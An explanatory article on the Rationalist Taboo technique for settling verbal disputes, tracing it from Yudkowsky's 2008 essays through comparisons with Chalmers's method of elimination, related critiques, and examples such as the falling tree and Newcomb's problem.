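# Rationalist Taboo: resolving disputes about words by banning the contested word

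## Where the technique came from and what problem it addresses

Rationalist Taboo is a technique for arguments that have got stuck on a word. The participants agree to stop using the word and its synonyms for the rest of the discussion, and each describes what they meant by it instead. The aim is to find out whether they disagree about anything besides the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out the technique in a short February 2008 essay, *Taboo Your Words*. Asking someone to "taboo" a word is now common on the discussion site LessWrong.

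The name comes from Taboo, a party game that Hasbro sells. A player has to get a partner to guess the word on a card without saying that word or any of the five others listed with it. The forbidden words for "baseball" might be "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" and "base". Yudkowsky described baseball as a made-up conflict between groups, in which people hit "a thrown spheroid" with a long piece of wood and then run between four safe spots. He admitted that "It's what the Yankees play" might win faster. Readers agreed, and suggested "Babe Ruth" and "nine innings and three outs". One of them pointed out that Yudkowsky's description fits rounders just as well.

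All of that is true, and it shows how little of the game Yudkowsky kept. In the game the banned word is the prize, and any hint that brings it to the partner's mind is a good hint. Yudkowsky wanted the word gone. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, which he posted the next day, he complained that five banned words are far too few, because a player can go on thinking in the old terms and just pick a label that the card left out. In his version a bat becomes a tapering wooden rod that a person can grip and swing, and a base becomes a fixed spot where the rules make a runner safe. He called this "original seeing". A short familiar word, he thought, rushes in ahead of the details and hides them. (A commenter objected that "spheroid" is only a synonym for "ball", which is fair.)

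### The essays on words

By early 2008, Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a study of how to design a benevolent AI, and was posting almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He founded LessWrong soon afterwards, and the essays moved there. Its readers call the full series, written from 2006 to 2009, the Sequences.

The essays about language form a 28-part sequence, *A Human's Guide to Words*. According to the archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the sequence opened with "The Parable of the Dagger" on 1 February 2008 and closed with "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong" on 6 March. "Taboo Your Words", the fifteenth essay, appeared on 15 February, between "Empty Labels" on the 14th and "Replace the Symbol with the Substance" on the 16th.

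*Empty Labels* supplied the basic move of replacing a word with its definition. Yudkowsky tried it on the textbook syllogism: all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, therefore Socrates is mortal. If "human" means "mortal featherless biped", the first premise becomes "all mortal featherless bipeds are mortal", and nobody can put Socrates in that class without already knowing that he is mortal. The conclusion only looked like a discovery because the word "human" obscured the fact that mortality was already part of the definition.

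Commenters thought this was unfair to Aristotle. One said that mortality was never part of his definition of a human, and that without it the premise becomes "all featherless bipeds are mortal", which is a bit more interesting. Yudkowsky told another that he had a later, Aristotle-influenced tradition in mind, and that he knew Aristotle from secondary sources. The commenters may well be right about the history. But their corrected syllogism supports the method, because once the word is removed, anyone can see whether the premise makes a claim about the world or only repeats the definition.

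### The argument about the falling tree

The main example in these essays is the old riddle about a tree that falls in a forest where no one hears it. Yudkowsky remembered seeing people quarrel over it. In *Disputing Definitions*, posted on 12 February, he wrote the quarrel as a dialogue between two invented characters, Albert and Barry, with notes on where it goes wrong.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an argument about whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if no one hears it. Albert says it does, because every falling tree he has listened to made a sound and he doesn't believe the world changes when he isn't looking. Barry asks how something can be a sound if no one hears it. Yudkowsky allows that Barry may have talked himself into this position only moments earlier, while looking for a flaw in Albert's argument. Albert then brings in physics: the trunk hits the ground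 and sends vibrations through the earth and the air, and without them the energy of the fall would have nowhere to go. Barry answers that there is no hearing without a nervous system in range. Each could now accept the other's description of the forest, because Barry hasn't denied the vibrations and Albert hasn't claimed that anyone was listening.

Then they insult each other. Yudkowsky leaves the insults in because after them neither man can back down without losing face.

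Albert and Barry are now arguing about the word "sound" instead of the tree, but neither of them notices. Albert says that vibrations are a sound "by definition", and Barry says that an unheard event, by definition, is not. Albert points out that a computer can record vibrations with nobody around and that people call the result a "sound file", which is evidence about how people use the word, not about trees. Barry proposes checking the dictionary, and Merriam-Webster has a definition for each of them, pressure waves under 2c and the sensation of hearing under 2b. Yudkowsky comments that lexicographers record usage and have no power to legislate it, so if people use a word in two ways, the dictionary will have two entries. Albert falls back on common usage, since anyone who heard a recording of the tree would call it a sound. Barry replies that he can define a word as he likes if he is consistent,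 and asks who put Albert in charge of common usage. The argument stalls there, though they don't disagree about any fact about the forest.

This is a verbal dispute, which arises only because the parties differ over what a word means. Yudkowsky ends with a comic scene in which he travels back to just before the quarrel and asks Albert and Barry how "sound" should be defined. Albert doesn't see why it would matter, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. The scene fits the common experience that people start to care about a definition once they need it to win an argument, though it is made up and so isn't evidence.

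### Why the question still feels open

Yudkowsky accepts the standard diagnosis that Albert and Barry use "sound" in two senses, but it doesn't explain why their argument feels like one about trees. He had taken up that puzzle a day earlier in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, using an imaginary factory.

Suppose workers sort blue eggs, called "bleggs", most of which contain vanadium, from red cubes, called "rubes", which contain palladium. About 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium instead, though they glow in the dark as reliably as the rest. A worker should treat one of these eggs as a rube if she needs to know which bin it goes in, but as a blegg if she wants to know whether it will glow. Once she has checked its colour, shape, texture, glow and contents, she no longer needs to know whether it is a blegg, but she may still feel like asking whether it *really* is one.

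Yudkowsky's explanation compares two ways of wiring up a classifier. A pairwise network links every observable feature to every other, so that seeing blue raises the expectation of an egg shape, of vanadium and so on. With N features that takes N(N−1)/2 links, which is ten for five features and 4,950 for a hundred. A hub network adds a central unit for the category and links each feature only to that, so a hundred features need only a hundred links. The hub design is faster and uses fewer resources, and Yudkowsky thinks it the better candidate for "something vaguely like" what the brain does. But the hub doesn't correspond to anything a person could check. Once every feature's value is known, nothing in the pairwise network is left undetermined, while the hub in the other network can still be on or off. To people whose brains work this way, the unset hub feels like an unanswered question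 about the object rather than an unset unit in their heads. Yudkowsky's real-world example was Pluto, whose position, path, shape and mass were known while people still argued over whether it was a planet.

This is a sketch of the psychology, and Yudkowsky ran no experiment to support it. It does explain why these arguments are so hard to settle. Albert and Barry already know everything relevant about the forest, so more facts about it won't help them. The sketch also suggests why banning the word might help, because a speaker who can't use the category has to describe the features instead.

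### How far people's concepts differ

This problem would matter little if cases like Albert and Barry's were rare. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how many different concepts people attach to the same common noun. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online work platform. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant got one target and 36 pairs of others from the same category, and chose which of each pair was more like the target. Someone given "finch", for example, might have to say whether a whale or a penguin was more like a finch. Each pair appeared twice, to test whether people would repeat their answers. On each trial, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

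People gave the same answer on 88% of the repeats, so they weren't choosing at random, but agreement between different people averaged only 50%. The researchers then grouped participants with similar answers, using a statistical model that favors fewer groups unless the data support more. They set the model's noise level to match the noise in the repeats, so that ordinary inconsistency wouldn't be counted as a separate concept. With about a hundred people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Marti and colleagues then applied a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that at least ten to thirty variants of a common noun exist in the wider population. The chance that two random people belong to the same group was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians.

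Participants were mostly unaware of this. They guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, even for answers that almost nobody shared. Their estimates rose reliably only when actual agreement exceeded roughly 80%. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, and their answers produced similar numbers of groups.

These results tell us less about Albert and Barry than the headline numbers suggest. Someone who finds penguins more like whales and someone who finds them more like chickens have different concepts by this measure, but they would pick out the same birds at a zoo. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* likewise notes that people don't all disagree on the basic definition of a penguin. Albert and Barry have a bigger problem because they differ in their membership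 test, Yudkowsky's term for the condition a person actually uses to decide whether a word applies. In the second experiment, most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues concede that some splits of this kind could come from different ideas of what the adjective means. There is also evidence that common words make people's concepts more alike, as the subtitle of *Mind Melds* (2024) states.

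So the study is weak evidence that membership tests often differ, but much better evidence that people assume they agree without checking. That assumption keeps Albert and Barry arguing about the forest.

### What was new

Yudkowsky called the technique one of the "nonstandard tools" in his toolbox, but commenters disputed that it was nonstandard. One, signing as "g", saw it as a close relative of verificationism, the logical positivists' view that a statement has meaning only if it can be paraphrased in terms of observable things. Hanson wrote that he had always done this when a conversation got stuck on a word, but that other people usually weren't interested in following his lead. Later commenters mentioned Alfred Korzybski, founder of the general semantics movement, for the idea of numbering the different uses of a term. They also named the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, whose "precization"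 replaces a disputed word with several more exact ones, such as knowledge₁ and knowledge₂.

Critics said often enough that LessWrong had "badly reinvented" analytic philosophy that in 2020 the writer S. Reason offered bounties for clear precedents. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) points out that Yudkowsky openly cites many of his influences, including the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James and the general semantics writers Korzybski and S. I. Hayakawa. Reason also thinks that critics who call the sequence recycled positivism have misread it, since it argues at length against the positivists' view of words and definitions. That may be right about the sequence, but the resemblance that "g" noticed is hard to deny for this technique, because Yudkowsky tells people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms". Reason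 doesn't claim to have settled who came first, and says that a proper survey would take years. But Reason notes that the philosopher David Chalmers published a nearly identical method in 2011, which counts against the idea that the technique was already in philosophy textbooks.

The commenter who brought up Naess made the most specific claim that the technique was new. Precization keeps the contested word and splits it, whereas Yudkowsky bans it. The commenter couldn't recall any earlier writer who recommended banning the word as a general method for resolving verbal disputes. That claim rests on one reader's memory, but a contributor to LessWrong's wiki made the same distinction in December 2014. The contributor wrote that philosophers have a parallel procedure called "unpacking", in which they expand a doubtful term into its parts but don't require anyone to stop using it afterwards.

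Yudkowsky took a few days to get to an outright ban. In "Disputing Definitions" he still suggested that Albert and Barry could either describe the event in lower-level terms or split the word by coining one each, "alberzle" for the vibrations and "bargulum" for the hearing. Three days later he warned against inventing a replacement word, because a new short label can serve as the same sort of handle as the old one. That fits his account of the hub, since a coined or numbered word can get a hub of its own. Yudkowsky thought that banning a word takes more effort than defining it carefully but works "way way better". Whether it does work better is an empirical question, and he didn't offer a test.

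## How to taboo a word, step by step

Yudkowsky never set the procedure out as a list, but his examples run in the same order:

1. Find the word that the argument seems to turn on.
2. Ban it for the rest of the discussion, along with its short synonyms.
3. Have each person describe what they meant, in terms of what an observer would see and what goes on inside the thing.
4. Compare the descriptions.
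5. If a word in one of the descriptions starts a new argument, ban that word too and go round again.

Albert and Barry, who got stuck over whether the falling tree makes a sound, need only one round. In *Taboo Your Words*, once "sound" is banned, Albert says that the tree meets the membership test "this event generates acoustic vibrations". Barry says that it doesn't meet the test "this event generates auditory experiences". These are different tests, so both can be right about the same tree.

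If they argued over "acoustic vibrations", Albert could switch to "pressure waves in a material medium". If they then argued over "wave", he could write down the wave equation, which in one dimension is ∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x², where p is the air pressure at position x and time t, and c is the speed of sound. Roughly, the more sharply the pressure at one point differs from the pressure around it, the harder the air pushes it back. Barry can replace "auditory experience" too. Yudkowsky's replacement is a form of sensory processing in the human brain that takes in a series of frequency mixes over time. Barry might not accept it, because it assumes that hearing is just brain processing, which many philosophers deny.

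A comment under the essay, probably by Yudkowsky since its writer apologizes for having forgotten to mention the rule, adds "You can't Taboo math". Anyone may state an equation at any time, but the other person may point to a symbol and ask what it applies to. Yudkowsky's favorite example was Bayes's rule, which he thought describes evidence without words like "supports" or "proves". On this account, an observation E is evidence for a hypothesis H if P(E|H) is greater than P(E|not H), meaning that E is more likely if H is true than if it is false. Being able to ask about symbols matters here because statisticians have long disagreed about whether P stands for a frequency or a degree of confidence.

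### When people agree on a word and nothing else

The two people arguing about the tree only seem to disagree. Yudkowsky's other example, about Socrates and the hemlock, shows a real disagreement hidden by a shared word. Suppose Albert and Barry both say that Socrates is human, but Albert's definition of "human" includes dying after drinking hemlock, and Barry's includes surviving it. They would agree that Socrates is human, yet expect different things to happen when he drinks. Dropping the word makes their disagreement obvious, and an observation could settle it, unlike the quarrel about the tree.

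The example is artificial, because nobody uses "human" the way Barry does. Yudkowsky thought religion provided a real one. Believers of different faiths may seem united until they have to say what they believe in without the word "God", and why they believe it without the word "faith". He expected most of them to be unable to answer, because he thought their belief consisted mostly of professing it. That conclusion is too quick, because failing to describe something is only weak evidence that there is nothing to describe. Most people who can ride a bicycle can't describe how they keep it upright.

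### Why not just define the word?

In Yudkowsky's example, Albert says that people have free will and Barry says that they don't. Yudkowsky would ask them to describe what they think people do or do not have, without using "free will", "choose", "act", "decide", "determined", "responsible" or their synonyms. He disagrees with the usual advice to define their terms. He supposes that most philosophers would ask each of them for an exact definition, and that each would happily talk for hours.

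The list is long because people usually explain these words with one another. They say that free will is the power to choose, that choosing is deciding, and that a decision is free if the person is responsible for it. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky writes that someone who tries to define such terms will "just go in circles".

One reader of *Taboo Your Words* tried the exercise on three friends. The first argued against free will, starting with "We don't choose a lot of things in life", and thought he had succeeded because he had used only one banned word. The other two asked ChatGPT. One answer was "the ability to make independent and unconstrained selections", which only replaces "choices" with a synonym, and the reader found a similar problem in the other. It's a tiny sample, but it suggests how easily a person can avoid the banned words and still rely on the same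 idea.

Another commenter objected that none of this was new, since schoolteachers already tell children not to define a word by its synonyms. That's a fair point about the descriptions themselves, because "acoustic vibrations" is an acceptable dictionary definition of "sound". But people who only define "sound" go on using the word, and ten minutes later both sides may have forgotten which sense they meant. They can also still fight over whose definition is right, which is how Albert and Barry ended up at the dictionary. Banning the word prevents both problems.

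### Seeing the thing in detail

*Replace the Symbol with the Substance* applies the technique, so far used by two people in an argument, to one person thinking alone. Yudkowsky advises visualizing the thing instead of naming it, in order to notice details such as the stitching on a baseball. The "ball" becomes a leather-covered object with symmetrical stitching, hard but not as hard as metal, that a player can throw, catch or hit with a wooden rod. A commenter compared this to the advice that novelists should show and not tell, which means describing what a character does instead of using the word "jerk".

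Yudkowsky imagines a student who wants a well-paid job. The job requires a master's degree, the master's requires a bachelor's, and the bachelor's requires a class in twelfth-century knitting patterns. The student works hard in the class but plans to forget everything after the exam. Asked why they go to class, the student could say that people go to "school" to get an "education" and a "degree", which sounds sensible. Without those three words, the student has to admit to sitting next to bored teenagers, listening to familiar material, forgetting it after the test and receiving a piece of paper with writing on it.

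This is a harsh picture of school, where plenty of students do learn, but Yudkowsky uses it to show how a category can displace the goal it stood for. Some people learn in classrooms, and we say they are "getting an education", so getting an education comes to seem good in itself. But the phrase also covers everyone who attends, whether or not they learn. A student who wanted to learn, and who thinks of that goal as "getting an education", can then meet the goal just by attending. Yudkowsky compares this to schools that have to produce good test scores and so spend all their time teaching to the test.

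Categories do this because they leave out information. Someone who hears that a coin landed heads doesn't know which way the head is facing, and almost never cares. This becomes a problem when the missing information matters, and a student can recover it by describing the day in detail.

Yudkowsky then applied the warning to his own technique. "Playing Taboo" is a category too, and some things fall under it without making anyone look harder. So he calls the rationalist version a voluntary handicap, in which people have to stop themselves from using synonyms that nobody listed. He had written his essay *The Simple Truth* while trying to explain truth without words such as "accurate", "correct", "represent" and "belief". The word "true" appears in the essay, which would break the rules of Hasbro's game, but it isn't part of the explanation. Yudkowsky asked readers to judge the essay by whether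 it did its job.

### Whether to coin a new word

Yudkowsky's warning against replacement words is in some tension with his earlier suggestion that Albert and Barry coin "alberzle" and "bargulum". He had a good reason for suggesting this in *Disputing Definitions*, since neither man would have to back down or lose face. It works in the story. When the tree comes up again, Barry says it makes an alberzle but not a bargulum, and asks for the next question.

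Yudkowsky doesn't reconcile the two passages, but the example suggests a way to. By the time Albert and Barry get their new words, each knows what both words stand for. "Alberzle" is short for "acoustic vibrations", and either man can swap the long form back in. Two words have also replaced one, which removes the ambiguity. If they had instead agreed to call free will "frimble" before describing anything, Albert would say that people have frimble, Barry would say that they don't, and they would still have the same dispute. A new label helps only if it abbreviates a description that both sides already have.

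A commenter on *Taboo Your Words* suggested a compromise along these lines. The speaker describes baseball in full once, says that "sportsball" will stand for that description, and uses "sportsball" from then on. The new word is nearly as short as "baseball" and lacks its associations. It may pick up associations of its own, so this method probably suits a single conversation better than long-term use.

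### What it costs

"Sportsball" was an answer to the most practical complaint about the technique, that long descriptions are hard to follow. A commenter called Jiro made this complaint, comparing the technique to copying out a block of code every time instead of giving it a name and calling it. Someone who announced a day off work to attend "an artificial group conflict" with a wooden cylinder and four safe positions would get odd looks. The listener has to work through the whole description and then ignore most of it, since the four safe positions have nothing to do with the day off.

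Another commenter, Nornagest, accepted the comparison but used it to defend the technique. Programmers rewrite a ready-made function when they suspect that it has unwanted side effects, and a contested word is like that. Nornagest also mentioned a well-known anthropology paper about the Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards), a tribe that douses itself daily in hot water and rubs its limbs with a paste of fat and ash. Jiro replied that the joke depends on readers not understanding what they are reading. Both are right, so a decent rule is to use these long descriptions only when people are stuck, since they are a nuisance otherwise.

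Jiro also worried that a dishonest opponent could demand one taboo after another until nobody can say anything intelligible. A well-meaning opponent could do similar damage by accident. In an example from the same thread, a professor lecturing on subatomic particles throws out a student who asks for a taboo on "atomic", and the commenter who made up the scene thought the professor was right. Nornagest answered that people who make such requests usually mean something reasonable, such as "I think we have different definitions of X". Complying is then quicker than arguing about motives, and people who want to derail a discussion have better ways to do it.

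Nornagest's advice seems right for most conversations, though either person may be suspicious of the other. The technique needs both people to be willing, and often one of them isn't. One reader who had used it for two years, and valued it, reported that it can take a while to convince the other person that it isn't a trick. Another asked a libertarian mailing list to argue about intellectual property without the words "good", "scarce" and "property", and nobody accepted.

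The method's hardest gap to fill is that it gives no way to choose which word to ban. A commenter showed this with Yudkowsky's example. If Albert expects Socrates to die and Barry doesn't, the word to taboo might be "hemlock". Albert could be thinking of a poisonous herb in the carrot family and Barry of tea made from a conifer, since English uses the same name for both. But to pick that word, someone would already have to suspect that it was the problem. The commenter suggested that the two design an experiment in enough detail that a stranger could run it without asking questions. They would have to write down how to prepare the drink, which would reveal the mistake. Another commenter suggested watching for a word that most of an argument depends on, or one that a speaker uses in two settings, like "rational" in economics and in morality.

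It's just as unclear when to stop. The researcher Wei Dai made up a debate about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes, an open one holding $1,000 and a closed one. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both, because nothing she does now can change what is inside. Under evidential decision theory, she should take only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always find the million. In Wei Dai's dialogue, A says that taking both is rational, and B says that taking only the closed box is. After they taboo "rational", A says that causal decision theory recommends two boxes, B says that evidential decision theory recommends one, and they congratulate each other on agreeing.

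Wei Dai asked what they had done wrong. One reply was that they had stopped too early, because they would still act differently if they were put in front of the boxes. That reply described the question they had missed as what "a reasonable person" should do, which replaces the banned word with a synonym. Alicorn, a LessWrong writer, proposed that each side say its choice "yields more money". They agree on what money is, so they are disagreeing openly again and can look for the next word to ban. The nearest thing to a stopping rule in Yudkowsky's essays is his advice in *Disputing Definitions* to keep track of "some testable proposition that the argument is actually about". A and B had lost track of theirs, which was what to do about the boxes.

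### Banning a word for good

All of these bans end with the conversation. Some people have wanted longer ones, and Yudkowsky came close himself. He ended *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* by hinting at "the most important word of all to Taboo", which he had often warned readers not to overuse. He didn't name it, but it was probably "rational". The title of Yudkowsky (2012), *Only say 'rational' when you can't eliminate the word*, sums up his standing advice about it. This is milder than a ban because it allows the word when no substitute works.

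In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, asked people to permanently stop saying "outside view" and "inside view". "Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, which is estimating how likely an event is from how often similar events happened in similar situations. Kokotajlo had praised the practice two years earlier. Since then he had heard people use the phrase for extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias by gut feeling, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. People had applied both labels to one well-known forecasting model. He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class.

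Kokotajlo mainly objected that the loose usage gave people credibility they hadn't earned. Reference class forecasting has a good reputation, backed by research on forecasting, so a person who says "on the outside view, that seems unlikely" can sound credible even if all they have is a hunch. Kokotajlo considered campaigning for the original meaning, but instead he offered a list of narrower terms, such as "analogy", "deference" and "anti-weirdness heuristic", and recommended every method on it for some situation. These are short labels, but like "alberzle" and "bargulum" they split one vague word into several clearer ones.

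Alex Altair reviewed the post negatively, though Altair found the distinction between the two views very useful. Altair thought many of the listed uses were perfectly valid, and argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", yet nobody proposes giving those words up. Altair's main objection was that a permanent ban misunderstands the technique. "The point is not to stop using a word," Altair wrote, but to put it aside so that you can remember why you wanted the concept. Altair preferred that people pause before saying "outside view" and ask what others mean by it. Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by his own. Some people had told him that the ban helped their conversations, while Altair remembered it doing harm, and Kokotajlo suggested that a poll would be the ideal way to find out whether it helped.

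Altair is right about the original technique, but a word can deserve retirement for reasons Yudkowsky never considered. Altair concedes in a footnote that enough misuse counts in favor of a ban. Kokotajlo's own post contains a better argument for the milder version. He describes asking people what they meant by "outside view" and learning that some had a dataset and others only a feeling that the idea was weird. Asking revealed the difference, and nobody had to give up the phrase. Another reader liked the post but kept using both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms. None of the narrower terms on the list covers that distinction.

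Alicorn's *Expressive Vocabulary* (2018) had addressed that reader's problem three years earlier. Its rule is that nobody should take away other people's word without offering a suitable replacement. Suppose a friend won't buy a dip because it is "full of chemicals". Replying that water is a chemical is pedantry, because everyone knows roughly what the friend means and English has no better word for it. "Toxins" might leave out a yellow food dye, and "additives" includes sugar, which is a separate complaint. Similarly, a grandmother who bans "technology" from the dinner table doesn't mean her glasses.

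Alicorn requires a replacement to be at least as good as the old word in every way that matters to the speaker, including its sound and number of syllables. One commenter objected that some words are too vague to be worth keeping, such as "natural", since nobody can say whether boiled tea leaves count. Alicorn answered that "loud" and "cold" have no sharp boundary either. Someone who says "It's cold, bring a jacket" indicates a direction on the temperature scale, which is usually enough for the listener.

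Hardly any permanent ban would pass this test. Permanent bans are also socially awkward, as *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on misleading technical terms, describes from experience. It's hard to give up a word while your friends still use it, because you have to derail the conversation to explain the new one, and you don't want to be "a blowhard about it". A temporary taboo avoids most of this, since everyone gets the word back afterwards. Alicorn mainly objects to people who pretend not to understand, and a request to taboo a word can be judged the same way. The request is fair if the person asking truly can't tell what the speaker means. It would be unfair to make it of the friend with the dip or the professor with the quarks, since both were clear.

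## How to tell whether a real disagreement remains, and the case of consciousness

In *Pragmatism* (1907), William James describes a group of people arguing about a man and a squirrel. The man walks quickly round a tree while the squirrel, clinging to the trunk, moves round it too, always keeping the trunk between them. The group disagrees about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James said that he does if "go round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing beside and behind the squirrel, because its belly faces him the whole time. Once that distinction is made, James wrote, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

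The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts from the squirrel example and asks how people can recognize a verbal dispute when they lack neat definitions like James's. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that a whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus may agree on every fact about whales, even though neither may be able to define "fish".

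A dispute can also be verbal when both sides' words mean the same thing. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows an example about Guido, a German speaker who thinks that the English "billion" means a million million, as the German "Billion" does. When a friend says that more than seven billion people are alive, Guido says that there are far fewer. He is trying to speak ordinary English, so his sentence means what it would mean if anyone else said it, and it's false, even though he isn't wrong about how many people there are.

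Chalmers's account covers Guido. It counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the dispute arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in that sentence. Cohnitz objects that young children use words long before they can have beliefs about what words mean. That may be so, but Chalmers offers the account as a pointer to something familiar, not as a strict definition. He also applies it to particular people, never to a sentence alone. Two people could have a real disagreement over "The man goes round the squirrel" if one of them thinks the animal was a mouse.

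### Looking for a sentence without the word

Chalmers calls his procedure the method of elimination:

1. Bar the word T.
2. Look for a sentence S′, without T, that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly substantive, and they can argue about S′ instead. If there isn't one, the dispute was wholly verbal, with an exception that turns out to matter for consciousness.

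Unlike Yudkowsky's technique, Chalmers's method includes a working test for whether a disagreement that remains without the contested word is part of the original dispute. Suppose the parties dispute a sentence S, and still disagree about a sentence S′ that doesn't use the word. S′ is part of the dispute if reasonable people who came to agree that S′ is true would then agree that S is true, and likewise if they agreed that S′ is false. For example, two people might disagree about whether O. J. Simpson, the American football player whom a jury acquitted of killing his ex-wife, is a murderer. Without using "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he cut her neck with a knife, so their dispute is about what happened.

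By contrast, once "planet" is barred from the dispute over "Pluto is a planet", it's hard to find anything about Pluto left to dispute. The parties might still disagree about whether astronomers should use whatever terms help science most, or whether tradition deserves respect. Settling that could end the argument, but only by settling what "planet" should mean, so Chalmers doesn't count that disagreement. He does think it's a real question what the word should mean, and that the answer depends on people's purposes.

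Banning the term "free will" resolves some disputes about free will but not others. Compatibilists say that people could have free will even if earlier events and the laws of nature determined everything they do, and incompatibilists deny it. Without the term, some pairs of philosophers still disagree about whether anyone in such a world would be morally responsible. Chalmers suggests P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson as one such pair. Other pairs, perhaps including J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, agree that people would have some responsibility, though not the kind that would justify punishing them for its own sake. They disagree only about whether that is enough to count as "free will".

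So nobody can say in general whether the free will debate is verbal. The example also shows a risk in banning "responsible" from the start, as Yudkowsky's version does, because some pairs of disputants need that word to say what they disagree about. Chalmers keeps the word until somebody disputes it.

### Numbered words

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers uses a special version of the method, the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They ban the word "freedom", call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂, and look for a disagreement about either one. Perhaps only one of them thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom₂, or that freedom₁ is what people really value. If they can't find any such disagreement, they were probably arguing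 about a word.

Like "alberzle" and "bargulum", each numbered word abbreviates a description that both people already have, so using them doesn't break Yudkowsky's rule against inventing a new word, though it may seem to. The two methods still differ, because Yudkowsky wanted people to picture the thing in detail, and writing "freedom₂" doesn't help them do that. The phrase "ultimate origin" could also hide a good deal of confusion, and Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the procedure on any expression that causes trouble.

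Someone may object that they still disagree about which of the two kinds *really is* freedom. Chalmers can't see what would depend on this once they agree about what each kind is like and what it's worth. He imagines a prize that someone will pay only if the man goes round the squirrel. The judges could decide whether to award it by settling how people use "go round". An argument about the exact position of a particle is normally just as pointless, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on that position, no decision about words would resolve the argument.

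Chalmers's method resembles Yudkowsky's so closely that a reader of *Taboo Your Words* asked how likely it was that Chalmers had got the idea there. Another reader answered 5%. Even that looks high, because Chalmers had applied the method to the word "physicalism" in a 2005 conference paper, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", more than two years before Yudkowsky's post. They probably arrived at the idea separately. Chalmers doesn't cite Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't mention him.

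### When the word is the point

Sometimes people can't put the word aside. When a court decides whether a killing was "murder", the definition of the word determines what happens to the defendant. Contracts work the same way. Chalmers's example is the Monty Python sketch in which a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. He and the other man disagree about what "argument" means, and the definition matters because he has paid for one.

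"Torture" and "terrorism" are harder cases because calling an act by either name condemns it. A philosopher can distinguish senses of "torture" and call the remaining dispute verbal, but people's attitude to an act may change a great deal once they count it as torture. A request to taboo the word is therefore not neutral. An official who proposes to drop it and describe the interrogation instead may be trying to be precise or to escape the condemnation.

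Chalmers hasn't always been willing to give up a word himself. He and Andy Clark argued that a man called Otto, who stores his memories in a notebook, literally has beliefs that are in the notebook. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should it Be?*, a 2018 talk, Chalmers admits that they could have coined "e-believe" for such cases. He defends using "believe" on the grounds that people, unlike ideal reasoners, have strong associations with words and so care which word a theory uses.

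The philosopher Herman Cappelen doubts that people can engineer words so easily. In *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, he accepts that the method of elimination is helpful but denies that it is an account of how to improve concepts. One of his complaints is that Chalmers has no theory of topics. For Cappelen, a topic is what people can keep talking about while a word's meaning shifts. Jon Cogburn (2019), in a review of Cappelen's *Fixing Language*, illustrates this with "salad". A diner can deplore the Jell-O salads of the 1970s while ordering a nest of shaved fennel with frozen parmesan "eggs", and still be talking about the same topic. Without a theory of topics, it's unclear when a discussion of freedom₁ is still about freedom.

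Cappelen also objects that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean. He thinks meanings depend partly on facts outside the speaker and change through processes that people mostly can't see or control. Announcing a new meaning for a word may therefore not be enough to give it that meaning.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reform English, but it matters much less to two people who number a word's senses for one conversation, since they only need to understand each other. Chalmers says in the talk that a new word has no wider community of users to defer to, and that he is happy to admit to changing the topic if the new one is interesting. That's fine for a philosopher inventing concepts, but it's a bit glib in an argument, because people who change the topic may settle a question they weren't arguing about.

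### Agreeing too soon

Wei Dai's two debaters tabooed "rational" and decided that they agreed about Newcomb's problem. They had found sentences they agreed on, but they skipped the second step of Chalmers's procedure, which is to look for a sentence they still disagreed on. "Causal decision theory recommends two boxes" was never part of their dispute, because a person can accept it and still take only one box.

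One commenter on *Taboo Your Words* said the mistake was one of relevance, because facts in an argument must be relevant to its purpose as well as correct. In another commenter's attempt to continue the dialogue, A says that taking both boxes yields more money than "counterfactually" taking one, and B asks A to taboo "counterfactually".

A could do that by saying that taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever is already in the closed one. B can accept this, and A can accept that players who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer. They now agree about the money but would still act differently, because they disagree about which of these facts *ought* to guide the player. "Ought" is hardly more basic than "rational", so the commenter who fell back on what a reasonable person "should" do may not have been careless, as there may be no better word.

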